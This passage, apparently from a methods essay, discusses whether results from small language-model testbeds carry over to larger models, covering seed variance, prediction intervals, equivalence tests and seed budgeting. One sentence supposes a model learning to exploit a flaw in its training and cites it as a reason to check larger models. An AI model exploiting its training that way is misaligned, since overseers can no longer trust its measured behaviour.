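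A whole data set can also change rank as model size increases. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared data sets at four model sizes from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The order of ordinary web collections was broadly stable, and the gaps between them widened with size. But MixtureVitae, which contains much instruction-like and reasoning material, rose from near the bottom to the middle. Perhaps the smallest models could not make much use of that material. If so, tests on small models would systematically underestimate the value of such data.

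All these checks stop at models that are small by current standards. DataDecide's largest model has less than eight times as many parameters as the 150M models that predicted its rankings 80% of the time. A later study of cheaper predictors, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), uses the same 1B models as its target. Heineman and colleagues calculated signal-to-noise ratios for models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they had to estimate the signal from other developers' models, which differ in much more than their data. The ratios also changed with size. HellaSwag's ratio fell from 40 at 1.5 billion parameters to 8 at 32 billion, while the ratio for a 500-question mathematics test rose from 0.9 to 4.3. A benchmark that separates data sets well at one size may therefore separate them poorly at another, and the 80% figure may not hold for a final model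 hundreds of times larger than the test models.

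## Does failure to replicate across seeds rule out transfer to larger models?

In the data-selection studies, small models often ranked two data sets correctly even though seed noise blurred their scores. According to one general argument, though, a result that appears in some seeds but not others gives no reason to expect the same result in a larger model. The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers mean a testbed finding as a claim about a training procedure, not about one set of weights.
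2. The large model is a fresh draw, which differs from the small runs in its seed and also in its size.
3. Changing the size disturbs a result at least as much as changing the seed does.

If changing the seed alone can remove the result, changing both the seed and the model size should be at least as likely to remove it.

Even if all three premises are true, this conclusion is too strong. If an effect appears in nine of ten small runs, it has failed to replicate in one seed, but another small run would probably still show it. The premises imply at most that researchers should be no more confident about a large run than about another small one, and 90% confidence is enough for many purposes. The argument is stronger when an effect appears in about half the runs, because then even another small run has only about an even chance of showing it.

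### Questions about one deployed model

Some questions are about a single model rather than the procedure that trained it. A company that wants to know why its released model gave a harmful answer needs to understand that model's weights. Biderman and colleagues give the example of data attribution, which means finding the training examples most responsible for some behaviour. One method estimates the influence each example would have if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, while another estimates the influence each example had on the existing model. Data seen late in training has more influence, so the two methods can give different answers, and researchers often confuse them.

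Trott considers the objection that all research on models' inner workings is of this kind, so nobody needs to generalize. He replies that researchers in the field mostly hope to find mechanisms that many models share. Without such mechanisms, they would have to study each important model separately and start again whenever a new one replaced it.

Neither point helps someone who relies on a small testbed. A researcher who can examine the deployed model directly doesn't need the result to transfer, but one who studies a small model in its place has to predict how a particular large run will behave, which is harder than predicting the average of many.

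A claim that something is possible needs only one example. If a model trained from one seed learns to exploit a flaw in its training, then the procedure can produce such a model, even if many other seeds don't. This doesn't prove that a larger model could do the same, but it is a reason to check.

### Small models made from the large one

Giving a small and a large model the same seed number doesn't link their starting weights, but a shared data order can create a weak link between the models. When Vyas and colleagues trained image classifiers of several widths on the same batches, particular batches caused early fluctuations in loss that were consistent across widths.

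A small model made from the large one is much more closely linked to it than one trained independently. Pruning removes parts of a trained network and keeps the rest, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs. Suppose half of all large runs learn one rule and half learn another, and pruning preserves the rule 95% of the time. We could then infer the large model's rule from its pruned version with 95% accuracy, while inferring it from an independently trained small model would be no better than guessing. Sellam and colleagues accordingly list pruning attention heads as an example of a paired comparison. A distilled model starts from its own weights, so it is more likely to share its parent's answers than its circuits.

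However, common ancestry doesn't guarantee similar predictions. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) recorded the log-probability each model gave to each of 10,000 passages from the Pile, and estimated the divergence between models from the squared distances between their sets of log-probabilities. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte between a model and its fine-tuned version, and 0.44 between a model and a copy with 8-bit weights. Two 410M Pythia runs with different seeds were only about 0.1 apart.

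A compressed copy may therefore differ more from its parent than two independent runs differ from each other. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different models and the Pythia runs all trained on the Pile. But compression shifted related models in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between the shifts of 0.91 to 0.98 within three model families. A researcher could therefore estimate the shift from other models and allow for it.

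Pruned and distilled models are useful for studying a large model that already exists. They can't help a developer decide how to train one.

### Whether size matters more than the seed

Kishino and colleagues also compared the effects of seed and size. They found a divergence of about 0.1 between seeds at 410M and of 0.15 to 1.7 between runs of different sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They describe the differences between sizes as substantially larger. They left out the two failed 410M runs, so the baseline describes only successful training.

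The lower end of that range supports the premise less than it appears to. Runs of different sizes also have different starting weights, so part of the 0.15 comes from the seed. Squared distances from independent sources add, so if seeds at the larger size were also 0.1 apart, the change of size would contribute only 0.05 for the closest pair, half as much as the seed. The share due to size would be somewhat greater if larger models vary less between seeds, as Fehlauer and colleagues found up to 410M. For the most distant pair, nearly all of the 1.7 must come from size.

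The premise also depends on what the researcher measures. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT at five sizes with ten pretraining seeds each, then fine-tuned every model five times. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, a BERT-Large model was right and a BERT-Base model wrong on 7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 4.5%, so the two gave different answers to at least 11.5%. But two BERT-Base models with different pretraining seeds gave different answers to 10.6%.

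Changing both size and seed affected individual answers little more than changing the seed alone did. But average accuracy rose by about 2 points from BERT-Base to BERT-Large, while the standard deviation between runs was only 0.2 points.

A change of size can also have a large effect that favours the result, if larger models consistently move towards the behaviour that some small runs already show. In that case, the argument's assumption that a bigger disturbance makes transfer less likely doesn't hold.

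### Results that become reliable as models grow

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found such a case in ten Pythia seeds at each of five sizes. In their repetition task, the model reads a string followed by the same string without its last token, and must supply that token. They counted a run as successful if it ranked the right token first at the end of training. Some runs of the smaller models failed, but all ten succeeded at both 160M and 410M.

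Someone with only the smaller runs would have seen a result that failed to replicate across seeds. If they accepted the argument, they would have had no reason to expect the result in larger models, where it turned out to be more reliable.

The experiments also suggest why. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped just as certain attention heads learned to find the previous token and to copy. To test whether the heads' new attention patterns caused the jump, the researchers inserted patterns from the next checkpoint into the last checkpoint before the jump. Replacing the patterns in the 16 heads where this helped most recovered most of the improvement.

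The jump came at different steps in different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. Since training ends at a fixed step, a slow run fails because it stops before the jump. Anything that speeds up learning will turn some of these failures into successes, and increasing model size seems to speed it up.

Each of these tests used a single prompt, which makes success in all ten runs less impressive. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts at 410M, only seven of the ten runs solved every one. So whether a result counts as reliable across seeds can depend on how many examples a run must get right.

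Larger models aren't always less sensitive to the seed. Zhong and colleagues found that changing the pretraining seed altered 10.7% of MNLI answers in the smallest BERT and 10.1% in the largest. Changing only the fine-tuning seed altered 7.2% of answers in the smallest model and 8.6% in the largest. A researcher who expects a seed-dependent result to become reliable with size needs evidence that this particular result does so.

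### Claims about the share of runs

A researcher can avoid much of the difficulty by making a claim about the distribution over seeds instead of about every run. If six of ten small runs learn a rule, the other four contradict the claim that models trained this way learn it. The researcher can instead claim that roughly 60% of them do, which is consistent with all ten runs and which another set of seeds could confirm. The share of successful runs might then be what transfers to the larger size.

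For a single large model, the small runs justify only a probability, not a definite forecast. If the share of runs that learn the rule stays the same at the larger size, the large run has about a 60% chance of learning it. A failure wouldn't refute this prediction, and a success would barely support it.

The assumption that the share stays the same is often wrong. In the addition task that Zhao and colleagues studied, the share rose gradually with size. It is therefore better to measure it at several small sizes and look for a trend. If the share is 20%, 40% and 60% at three successive sizes, a researcher can reasonably expect more than 60% at the next.

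A trend in the share of runs with a given outcome can't reveal a kind of outcome that no small run has. On the question-forming task, for example, the split between two rules appeared only in the larger models.

### Stable results that vanish at another size

A result that appears in every seed may not transfer to larger models either. Accuracy fell late in training in the smaller PolyPythias models, even in the median of ten runs, but not at 410M parameters.

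Baherwani and colleagues give a clearer example from an artificial task. The model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones, and the model has to learn which three. One-layer transformers solved the task reliably, but transformers of the same width with 8 or 12 layers did not solve it within 10,000 training steps. These results are averages over three seeds. The researchers suspect that stacking attention layers makes a single sparse pattern harder to learn. Longer training or another learning rate might have helped the deeper models, but running more seeds of the one-layer model would not have revealed their failure.

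The same thing happens with ordinary English. Zhong and colleagues compared BERT-Mini (4 layers) with BERT-Large (24 layers), using ten pretraining seeds for each size. For each seed, they combined the predictions of five fine-tuned models. On 0.48% of the MNLI questions, or about 47, all ten small models were right and all ten large models were wrong. If size made no difference to a question, the chance of this pattern would be at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

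After allowing for chance, they estimate that on at least 4% of the questions BERT-Large was less likely than BERT-Mini to be right, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Some of these questions have wrong or debatable labels, so the large models were not always at fault, but others are labelled correctly. In both cases the small models' answers were stable across seeds but did not transfer to the large models.

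Even a failure that occurs in every seed may not carry over to larger models. In the counting task that Zhao and colleagues used, every one-layer model failed on longer sequences, whatever its width, but many deeper models succeeded.

### A prediction interval for one large run

Stability across seeds is still useful evidence, and a simple model shows how much it contributes. Suppose a researcher measures some effect, such as the gain from a cleaner data set, in several small runs. The effect in one large run is then

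average effect in small runs + shift due to size + seed variation in the large run.

The researcher estimates the first part from n small runs and doesn't know the other two. If the errors are independent, the variance of the prediction error is

σ²(large) + σ²(small) / n + τ²,

where σ is the seed spread at each size, and τ is the standard deviation of the researcher's uncertainty about the shift.

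This separates seed variation from a shift, as Vyas and colleagues did for networks of different widths. In narrow networks, they found that the shift was larger than the seed variation. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) reports the opposite for a simpler problem, fitting polynomials. With enough data, the networks did worse than an infinitely wide one because of variation from their starting weights. Whether seed variation or the shift matters more therefore depends on the task, and both studies measured prediction error, not the effect of an intervention.

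Suppose ten seeds give a mean effect of 4 points with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error of the mean is 3/√10, or 0.95. The 95% confidence interval for the mean effect across small runs is about 1.9 to 6.1, so the average effect is clearly positive.

If size causes no shift and large runs have the same spread, the prediction error for one large run has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9/10), or 3.15. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 11. It extends 2.26 standard deviations each way instead of the usual 1.96 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The large run has about a 12% chance of showing an effect of the opposite sign.

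Under the same assumptions, about one small run in eleven would also show a negative effect. The effect's direction transfers to a large run about 88% of the time, even though the result doesn't replicate in every seed. The effect's size transfers much less well, since the interval is 14 points wide. Ninety more small runs would reduce the standard deviation only from 3.15 to 3.01, which would hardly narrow the interval. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the large run's own seed.

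Other assumptions give very different answers. In every row of this table, ten small runs have a mean effect of 4 points:

| Spread in small runs | Spread in large runs | Uncertainty about the shift (τ) | 95% interval for one large run | Chance of the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 to 11 | 12% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 7 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −5 to 13 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | −2 to 10 | 9% |

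When the spread is only 1 point in large runs, an effect that fails in some small runs will appear in almost every large one. In the last row, the small runs agree almost perfectly, but the large run still has a 9% chance of showing the opposite effect. Cutting the seed spread to a tenth only halves this risk because uncertainty about the shift remains.

A researcher cannot estimate τ from a single model size, however many seeds they run. They have to measure the effect at several sizes and see how much its average changes between them. Setting τ to zero, as in the first row, assumes that the average effect transfers exactly, which is often the question under study.

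The calculation also assumes that effects follow a bell curve. Suppose seven runs show a gain of 6 points and three show a loss of 1. The mean is 3.9 and the standard deviation 3.4, much as before, and the formula gives a 15% chance of the opposite sign. If the same two outcomes occur in the same proportions at the larger size, the chance is 30%, and no run will have an effect near the mean. When results fall into clusters, the share of runs in each cluster is a better basis for prediction than the mean and standard deviation.

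### Treating seed differences as something to explain

In these calculations, any difference between seeds counts as noise. Biderman and colleagues argue that this is a choice researchers often make without noticing. By averaging over seeds, researchers exclude whatever is specific to one seed from what they want to explain. The paper compares this to choices in other sciences, such as whether to treat eye colour as the thing that people inherit or to explain it by genes that control the proteins that determine it.

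Biderman and colleagues want theories to describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs, so they don't object to averaging itself. If a particular neuron detects indirect objects in one run, they regard its location as an accident of that run. But they complain that without systematic studies of variation, nobody knows which details are accidents.

The differences between seeds are also worth studying, because runs that differ only in seed are a natural experiment. If six of ten learn a rule, the training procedure alone can't explain which six, but comparing the successful and failed runs might show what learning the rule depends on. Biderman and colleagues cite work that trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

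A link of this kind could transfer even when the share of successful runs does not. Suppose that runs follow the rule exactly when they have a certain attention pattern, and that the pattern appears in 60% of small runs and 95% of large ones. A researcher could then predict whether a particular large model follows the rule by checking it for the pattern, without training any other large models.

However, such links are easy to find by accident. A measurement unrelated to the outcome will perfectly separate six successful runs from four failed ones about 1% of the time, so someone who tries 400 measurements should expect about four false leads. A promising pattern should therefore be tested on new seeds or with an intervention like the one Baherwani and colleagues used, in which the researcher supplies the pattern to a model that lacks it and checks whether the behaviour follows.

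## How many seeds a claim about faithfulness needs

The number of seeds a researcher needs depends on the claim. Five runs at each of two model sizes may be enough to show that the larger models score higher on average. Showing that the two sizes behave alike, or that a result appears in nearly every run, can take dozens.

### Differences between averages

Many claims compare the averages of two groups of runs, such as small and large models, or models trained on two data sets. Let σ be the seed spread and δ the smallest true difference that the researcher wants to be able to detect. The number of runs per group is

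n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no true difference. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a true difference of δ, to 80%. For 90% power, the 0.84 becomes 1.28 and the 16 becomes 21.

The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that the researcher knows this spread. In practice the researcher has to estimate it from the few runs being compared. The t-test, the usual test for comparing two averages, allows for this by requiring a larger gap between the averages to count as significant when there are few runs. Adding 1.96²/4, or about one run, to each group roughly makes up for the lost power.

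| True difference | Runs per group by the formula | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seed spreads | 4 | 5 |
| 1 seed spread | 16 | 17 |
| Half a seed spread | 63 | 64 |
| A quarter of a seed spread | 252 | 253 |

The number of runs needed to detect the same difference can vary widely between benchmarks. Given the spread between seeds that Madaan and colleagues measured in 7B models, detecting a 1-point difference would take 3 runs per group on HellaSwag, 12 on ARC Challenge and 74 on COPA.

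Recent guidance for language models uses the same formula. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. With a seed spread of about 5 points, it calculates that detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per group, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. It also notes that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* aimed for 90% power with a seed spread of 4.4 points. That would have taken about 11 runs per group for its largest effect and 40 for an effect half that size, and its researchers did not have the resources for either.

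Comparisons with too few runs can miss true differences and exaggerate the ones they detect. If the true difference is one seed spread, a comparison of five runs with five will detect it only 29% of the time. The observed difference has to be at least about 1.5 seed spreads to count as significant, so the experiments that detect the effect exaggerate it by roughly half or more. If a researcher selects an effect because it was significant in five small-model runs per group, then measures it accurately in larger models, it will probably look smaller there, even if model size makes no difference to it.

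Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warned of such exaggeration in language-processing research. Their calculations concern the number of test questions, not seeds. On MRPC, the sentence-matching test, they estimated that a new model would need to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. Researchers had claimed improvements averaging 0.63 points. Their advice to calculate power before running a comparison also applies to seeds.

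Some tests can't reach significance with very few runs, however clear the result. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two training methods with three seeds each, using a test that uses only the order of the scores. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and the first group has either the three highest or the three lowest scores in only two of them. The p-value therefore can't be below 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per group, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

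Other tests give too many false alarms when there are few runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports that when ten runs of one algorithm were divided into two groups of five, the groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so this one split shows that false alarms happen but not how often.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm to measure how often statistical tests find a difference when there is none. With small groups, a bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, came closer to 5%. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

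### Results that appear in every run or only in some

A claim that something happens in every run needs a different calculation. If a share p of all possible runs show a result, the chance that n runs all show it is pⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a lower bound on the true share:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all showing the result | 95% lower bound on the true share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
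| 25 | 89% |
| 59 | 95% |

When all five of a researcher's small runs develop some circuit, nearly half of all such runs might still lack it. Baherwani and colleagues found ten successes out of ten at 410M, which supports a claim about most runs but not about 95% of them. This calculation assumes only that the runs are independent, and doesn't require a normal distribution.

The same kind of bound applies when every run fails. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, calculates that zero successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 37%. That figure uses a two-sided 95% interval, and the one-sided calculation above would give 31%. The paper also points out that testing on 200 questions is not equivalent to training with 200 seeds.

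To see a rare outcome at least once, a researcher needs enough runs to make missing it unlikely. If the outcome occurs in a share q of runs, a 95% chance of seeing it takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

runs, which is 14 for an outcome in 20% of runs, 29 for 10% and 299 for 1%. Anyone looking for the smallest model that can learn some ability, or for a failure like those of the two 410M PolyPythias runs, should plan with these numbers. The handful of runs that is enough to compare averages will usually miss such outcomes.

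Measuring the share of runs that succeed accurately takes even more runs. If six of ten runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 26% to 88%. If all ten runs succeed at one model size and six of ten at another, an exact test gives p = 0.09, so even that difference could be due to chance. A researcher would need about 80 runs at each size to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true share of 60% from one of 80%. Zhao and colleagues used 80 to 250 seeds in their work on emergence, which is in the right range for this kind of claim, but few other studies use nearly as many.

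### The uncertainty of the seed spread

All calculations with σ depend on an estimate of the seed spread, and a few runs give a poor one. If n scores follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for the true spread runs from

s × √((n − 1)/χ²(upper)) to s × √((n − 1)/χ²(lower)),

where the two χ² values are the points that a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.5% and 97.5% of the time.

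| Runs | 95% interval for the true spread |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 times |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 times |

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimated its seed spread of 4.4 points from three runs, which scored 76.2, 76.4 and 68.7, and gives an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The scores could come from a wide bell curve or from a narrow one with an occasional failure, and three runs are too few to tell which. The intervals in the table don't hold when scores fall into clusters or some runs fail. If one run in ten fails, five runs will contain no failure 59% of the time, and their standard deviation then won't reflect the risk of failure.

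The number of runs a comparison needs grows with the square of the spread, so it is even more uncertain than the spread itself. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measured how unevenly speech-recognition systems treat different groups of speakers. From six seeds, it calculated that detecting a given difference between accents would take 94 seeds per system. The 95% interval for a spread from six runs is 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate, so the true number could be anywhere from about 37 to 560. The paper rightly calls its figures accurate only to an order of magnitude. It also found that the number of seeds needed fell by more than half when the systems had about twice as much training data, and it advises researchers to measure the spread in each setting instead of borrowing it from another.

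Underestimating the spread between seeds does the most harm, because it makes the main experiment too small. Colas and colleagues consider a pilot study of five runs that underestimates the spread by 40%, which happens about one time in six. The researcher would then plan 7 runs per group when 17 are needed, and would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect instead of 80%. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives. Their own example uses a pilot of five runs per algorithm and arrives at 10 runs per group for a test that looks for a difference in one direction only. The two-sided formula gives 13.

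Researchers can rarely do twenty pilot runs at every model size, but they can often combine small groups of runs. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) estimates one seed spread from repeated runs of five configurations by averaging their variances, giving more weight to configurations with more runs. Three seeds for each of five configurations would provide 5 × 2 = 10 degrees of freedom, as many as 11 runs of a single configuration. The interval would be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

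This works only if all the configurations have about the same spread. That is plausible for several data sets at one model size, but much less so for several sizes, because the spread behaves so differently across studies. Showing that the spread changes with size also takes many runs. With ten runs at each of two sizes, one measured standard deviation has to be at least twice the other for the difference to be significant. Detecting a true halving with 80% probability takes about 19 runs per size, again assuming the results follow a bell curve.

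### Showing that two sizes agree

Claiming that a testbed is faithful often means claiming that small and large models agree, for example that a cleaner data set raises scores by the same amount at both sizes. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish agreement, since comparing five runs with five will miss a true difference of one standard deviation across seeds 71% of the time. Running fewer seeds makes such a miss more likely, so counting "no significant difference" as agreement would favor testbeds tested with fewer seeds.

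Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher starts from the assumption that the sizes differ by at least some margin m, and looks for evidence against it. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets out the procedure for training runs:

1. Before the experiment, fix the margin.
2. Test whether the true difference is above −m, and separately whether it is below +m, each at the 5% level.
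3. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −m and +m.

The margin should be the largest difference that wouldn't matter for the purpose at hand. If small models gain 2 points from cleaner data, and a developer would make the same decision whether a large model gained 1.5 points or 2.5, a margin of 0.5 points is reasonable. Someone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can pick one wide enough to call almost any two model sizes equivalent.

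When the two sizes truly have the same average, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes about

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (σ/m)² ≈ 17 × (σ/m)²

runs per size. Showing that two sizes differ by less than the seed spread thus takes about 18 runs of each, with one added for the small-sample correction, and a margin of half the seed spread takes about 70. If the sizes truly differ by half the margin, the 17 becomes about 50. Agreement usually costs more to establish than a difference, because a margin small enough to be useful is normally smaller than the effects that researchers set out to detect.

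Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, applied a rule of this kind to compare models of 45 million and 185 million parameters, with three seeds each. They measured how much loss rises when a model sees some of its training data repeatedly instead of only fresh text. They fixed a margin of 0.005 bits per byte and required the 95% interval to lie within it, which is slightly stricter than using the usual 90% interval.

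When half of the training tokens came from a subset that the model saw eight times, the penalty was 0.0138 smaller in the larger model, with an interval of 0.0083 to 0.0192. Repetition hurt both models, so the direction of the effect transferred, but its size did not. When the model saw the subset only twice, the penalty was 0.0030 smaller in the larger model, and the interval ran from 0.0093 smaller to 0.0032 larger. Because that interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the experiment shows neither that the penalties differ nor that they are equivalent. If the average and the spread stayed the same, bringing the interval inside the margin would take nine seeds at each size instead of three.

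A one-sided claim can be enough. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* tested a constraint on the weights that raised the loss for some seeds and lowered it for others. Its intervals ruled out an improvement larger than 0.0049 at one training budget and 0.0003 at another. A developer can use these limits to decide whether to adopt the constraint without knowing whether it is slightly harmful or has no effect.

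### More test questions or more seeds

Adding test questions costs far less than training another model, but it leaves the seed term in Owen's variance formula unchanged.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the standard deviation between seeds is 4.4 points, and the sampling error of the 1,000-question test is given as ±3.4 points. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, as such figures usually are, the standard error from the questions is about 1.7 points. The table uses these realistic figures to show the standard error of an average score, ignoring cell noise.

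| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 run, 1,000 questions | 4.7 points |
| 1 run, 10,000 questions | 4.4 points |
| 3 runs, 1,000 questions | 3.1 points |
| 10 runs, 1,000 questions | 2.2 points |
| 10 runs, 10,000 questions | 1.5 points |

With a single run, using ten times as many questions barely reduces the error, while adding two more runs cuts it by a third. By ten runs, the questions are the larger source of error, so adding more of them is worthwhile. These figures are rough because the estimate of the spread between seeds comes from three runs.

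Extra questions help even less in comparisons between model sizes, because both sizes answer the same questions, so much of the sampling error cancels out of the difference.

### Sharing seeds between conditions

A paired design, like the one used with the MultiBERTs, needs fewer runs. To test a cleaner data set, for example, one can train two models from the same starting weights, one on each data set, and repeat this with other seeds. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, the number of pairs is about

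n = 16 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/δ)²,

plus about two for the small-sample correction. With a correlation of 0.8 and a true difference of one seed spread, 6 pairs are enough. That is 12 runs in total, compared with 34 in an unpaired design. With no correlation, pairing saves nothing.

Chai and Xiong used paired runs to measure a very small effect in their 45M-parameter models. They compared two ways of repeating the same total amount of data, one of which concentrated the repeats on fewer passages. The runs in each pair had the same starting weights and data-order seed. Over six pairs, concentrating the repeats raised the loss by 0.0039, with an interval of 0.0033 to 0.0045. They treat any difference below 0.002 between single unpaired runs as too small to interpret.

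Six pairs is also the minimum for their second test, which calculates how often an average difference at least as extreme as the observed one would arise if each pair's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. If all six differences have the same sign, p is 2/64, or 0.03, compared with 2/32, or 0.06, for five differences of the same sign.

Since a shared seed number barely links runs of different sizes, pairing a small run with a large one can make the result less precise. Three pairs leave two degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way. Treating the same six runs as two independent groups leaves four degrees of freedom, and the interval extends only 2.8 standard errors each way. The better design pairs each treated run with its control within each size, then compares the average effects between sizes as independent groups.

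Seeds shared within a pair should still vary between pairs. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible, including starting weights, data sampling and the search for hyperparameters. Suppose starting weights and data order each contribute a variance of 1. If ten runs all use the same data order, the variance of their average is 1 + 1/10 = 1.1, because the effect of that order is the same in every run and does not average out. If both vary, it is 2/10 = 0.2. Varying everything widens the spread between single runs but makes their average more accurate.

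In their experiments on five tasks, drawing a new training set contributed the most variance, though researchers usually vary a different source of randomness. New starting weights usually contributed less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search contributed about as much as new starting weights. These results support Bethard's objection to relying on seeds alone for broader claims.

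Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend considering the probability that one method beats another in a single run, as well as the difference in averages. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, a true difference of one seed spread gives the better method a 76% chance of winning. A difference of a tenth of a seed spread gives it only a 53% chance, yet would probably be statistically significant with about 1,600 runs per group. More seeds can therefore establish a difference that is too small to matter to anyone who will train the large model once.

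### Dividing a budget between sizes and seeds

Because large runs cost more than small ones, equal numbers of each are rarely the best use of a fixed budget. The variance of the difference between the two averages is σ²(small)/n(small) + σ²(large)/n(large). For a given total cost, it is lowest when

n(small) / n(large) = (σ(small) / σ(large)) × √(cost of a large run / cost of a small run).

In DataDecide, a 150M run took about 2% of the computation of a 1B run. If the spread between seeds is the same at both sizes, the best ratio is √50, or about seven small runs for each large one. Ten large runs and 71 small ones take about as much computation as 11 of each, but the variance of the estimated difference between the two sizes is 36% lower.

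A second choice is between many seeds at one size and a few seeds at several. Suppose a researcher has four model sizes in equal steps and wants to predict an effect at the next step up. Twelve runs at the fourth size estimate the effect there with a standard error of 0.29σ, but they don't measure how it changes with size. Fitting a straight line to the averages of three runs at each of the four sizes predicts the effect at the next size with a standard error of 0.71σ. If the effect follows a straight line, this second design has a smaller typical error than using the fourth-size estimate as the prediction whenever the effect changes by more than about 0.65σ per step. It also takes less compute, since most of its runs use smaller models.

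Chai and Xiong chose the second design for a follow-up with longer training, using three seeds at each of five sizes from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On web text, the penalty for heavy repetition fell from 0.032 to 0.025 between the two smallest sizes, but only to 0.022 by the largest. A researcher who had used the whole budget on runs at 45 million parameters would have measured the penalty very precisely at that size, but would have overestimated it by about half if they applied that result to 1.2 billion. For a broader survey, Chai and Xiong trained one run at each of 175 combinations of model size, training length and repetition, and used extra seeds at one size to judge which differences were too small to interpret.

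In studies of training data, too, training on many datasets can replace running many seeds on each. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, trained GPT-2 small on 96 artificial languages with three seeds for each. Because the languages combine five grammatical features in every possible way, a comparison of the two values of one feature has 144 runs on each side, even though three runs give little evidence about any single language.

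Running only a few seeds at each model size is a problem when outcomes fall into clusters. Three seeds can't show that 10% of runs at that size behave differently, and averaging over sizes won't reveal it. For claims about the share of runs in each cluster, a sensible compromise is to run many seeds at the two or three smallest sizes and a few at the others.

### When the large model exists only once

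Researchers often have only one run at large model sizes. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* cites two recent comparisons of training methods at 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method. The web-text experiments in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* mostly have two or three seeds at 7 billion parameters.

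Extra small runs only partly make up for having a single large run, because they don't reduce the large run's seed variation. If both sizes have a seed spread of σ, one large run and unlimited small runs give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 2.8σ. Ten runs of each size give the same chance of detecting a gap of 1.3σ.

Most of the benefit of adding small runs comes from the first ten or so. A 95% prediction interval for one more run extends 3.0 estimated standard deviations each way with five runs, 2.4 with ten and 2.1 with twenty, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. Without assuming a bell curve, the researcher can only check whether the large run falls outside the range of all the small ones. If size made no difference, the probability of this would be 2/(n + 1) with n small runs, so it takes 39 to lower it to 5%.

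These figures depend on the large model having the same seed spread as the small ones, which a single large run can't test. Several seeds at an intermediate size would at least show whether the spread changes with model size. If the budget allows, a second large run helps more than any number of additional small ones, because it lowers the detectable gap from 2.8σ to 2.0σ when small runs are plentiful. But two large runs give only a very crude check on the spread, since the 95% interval for it extends from 0.4 to 32 times the estimate.
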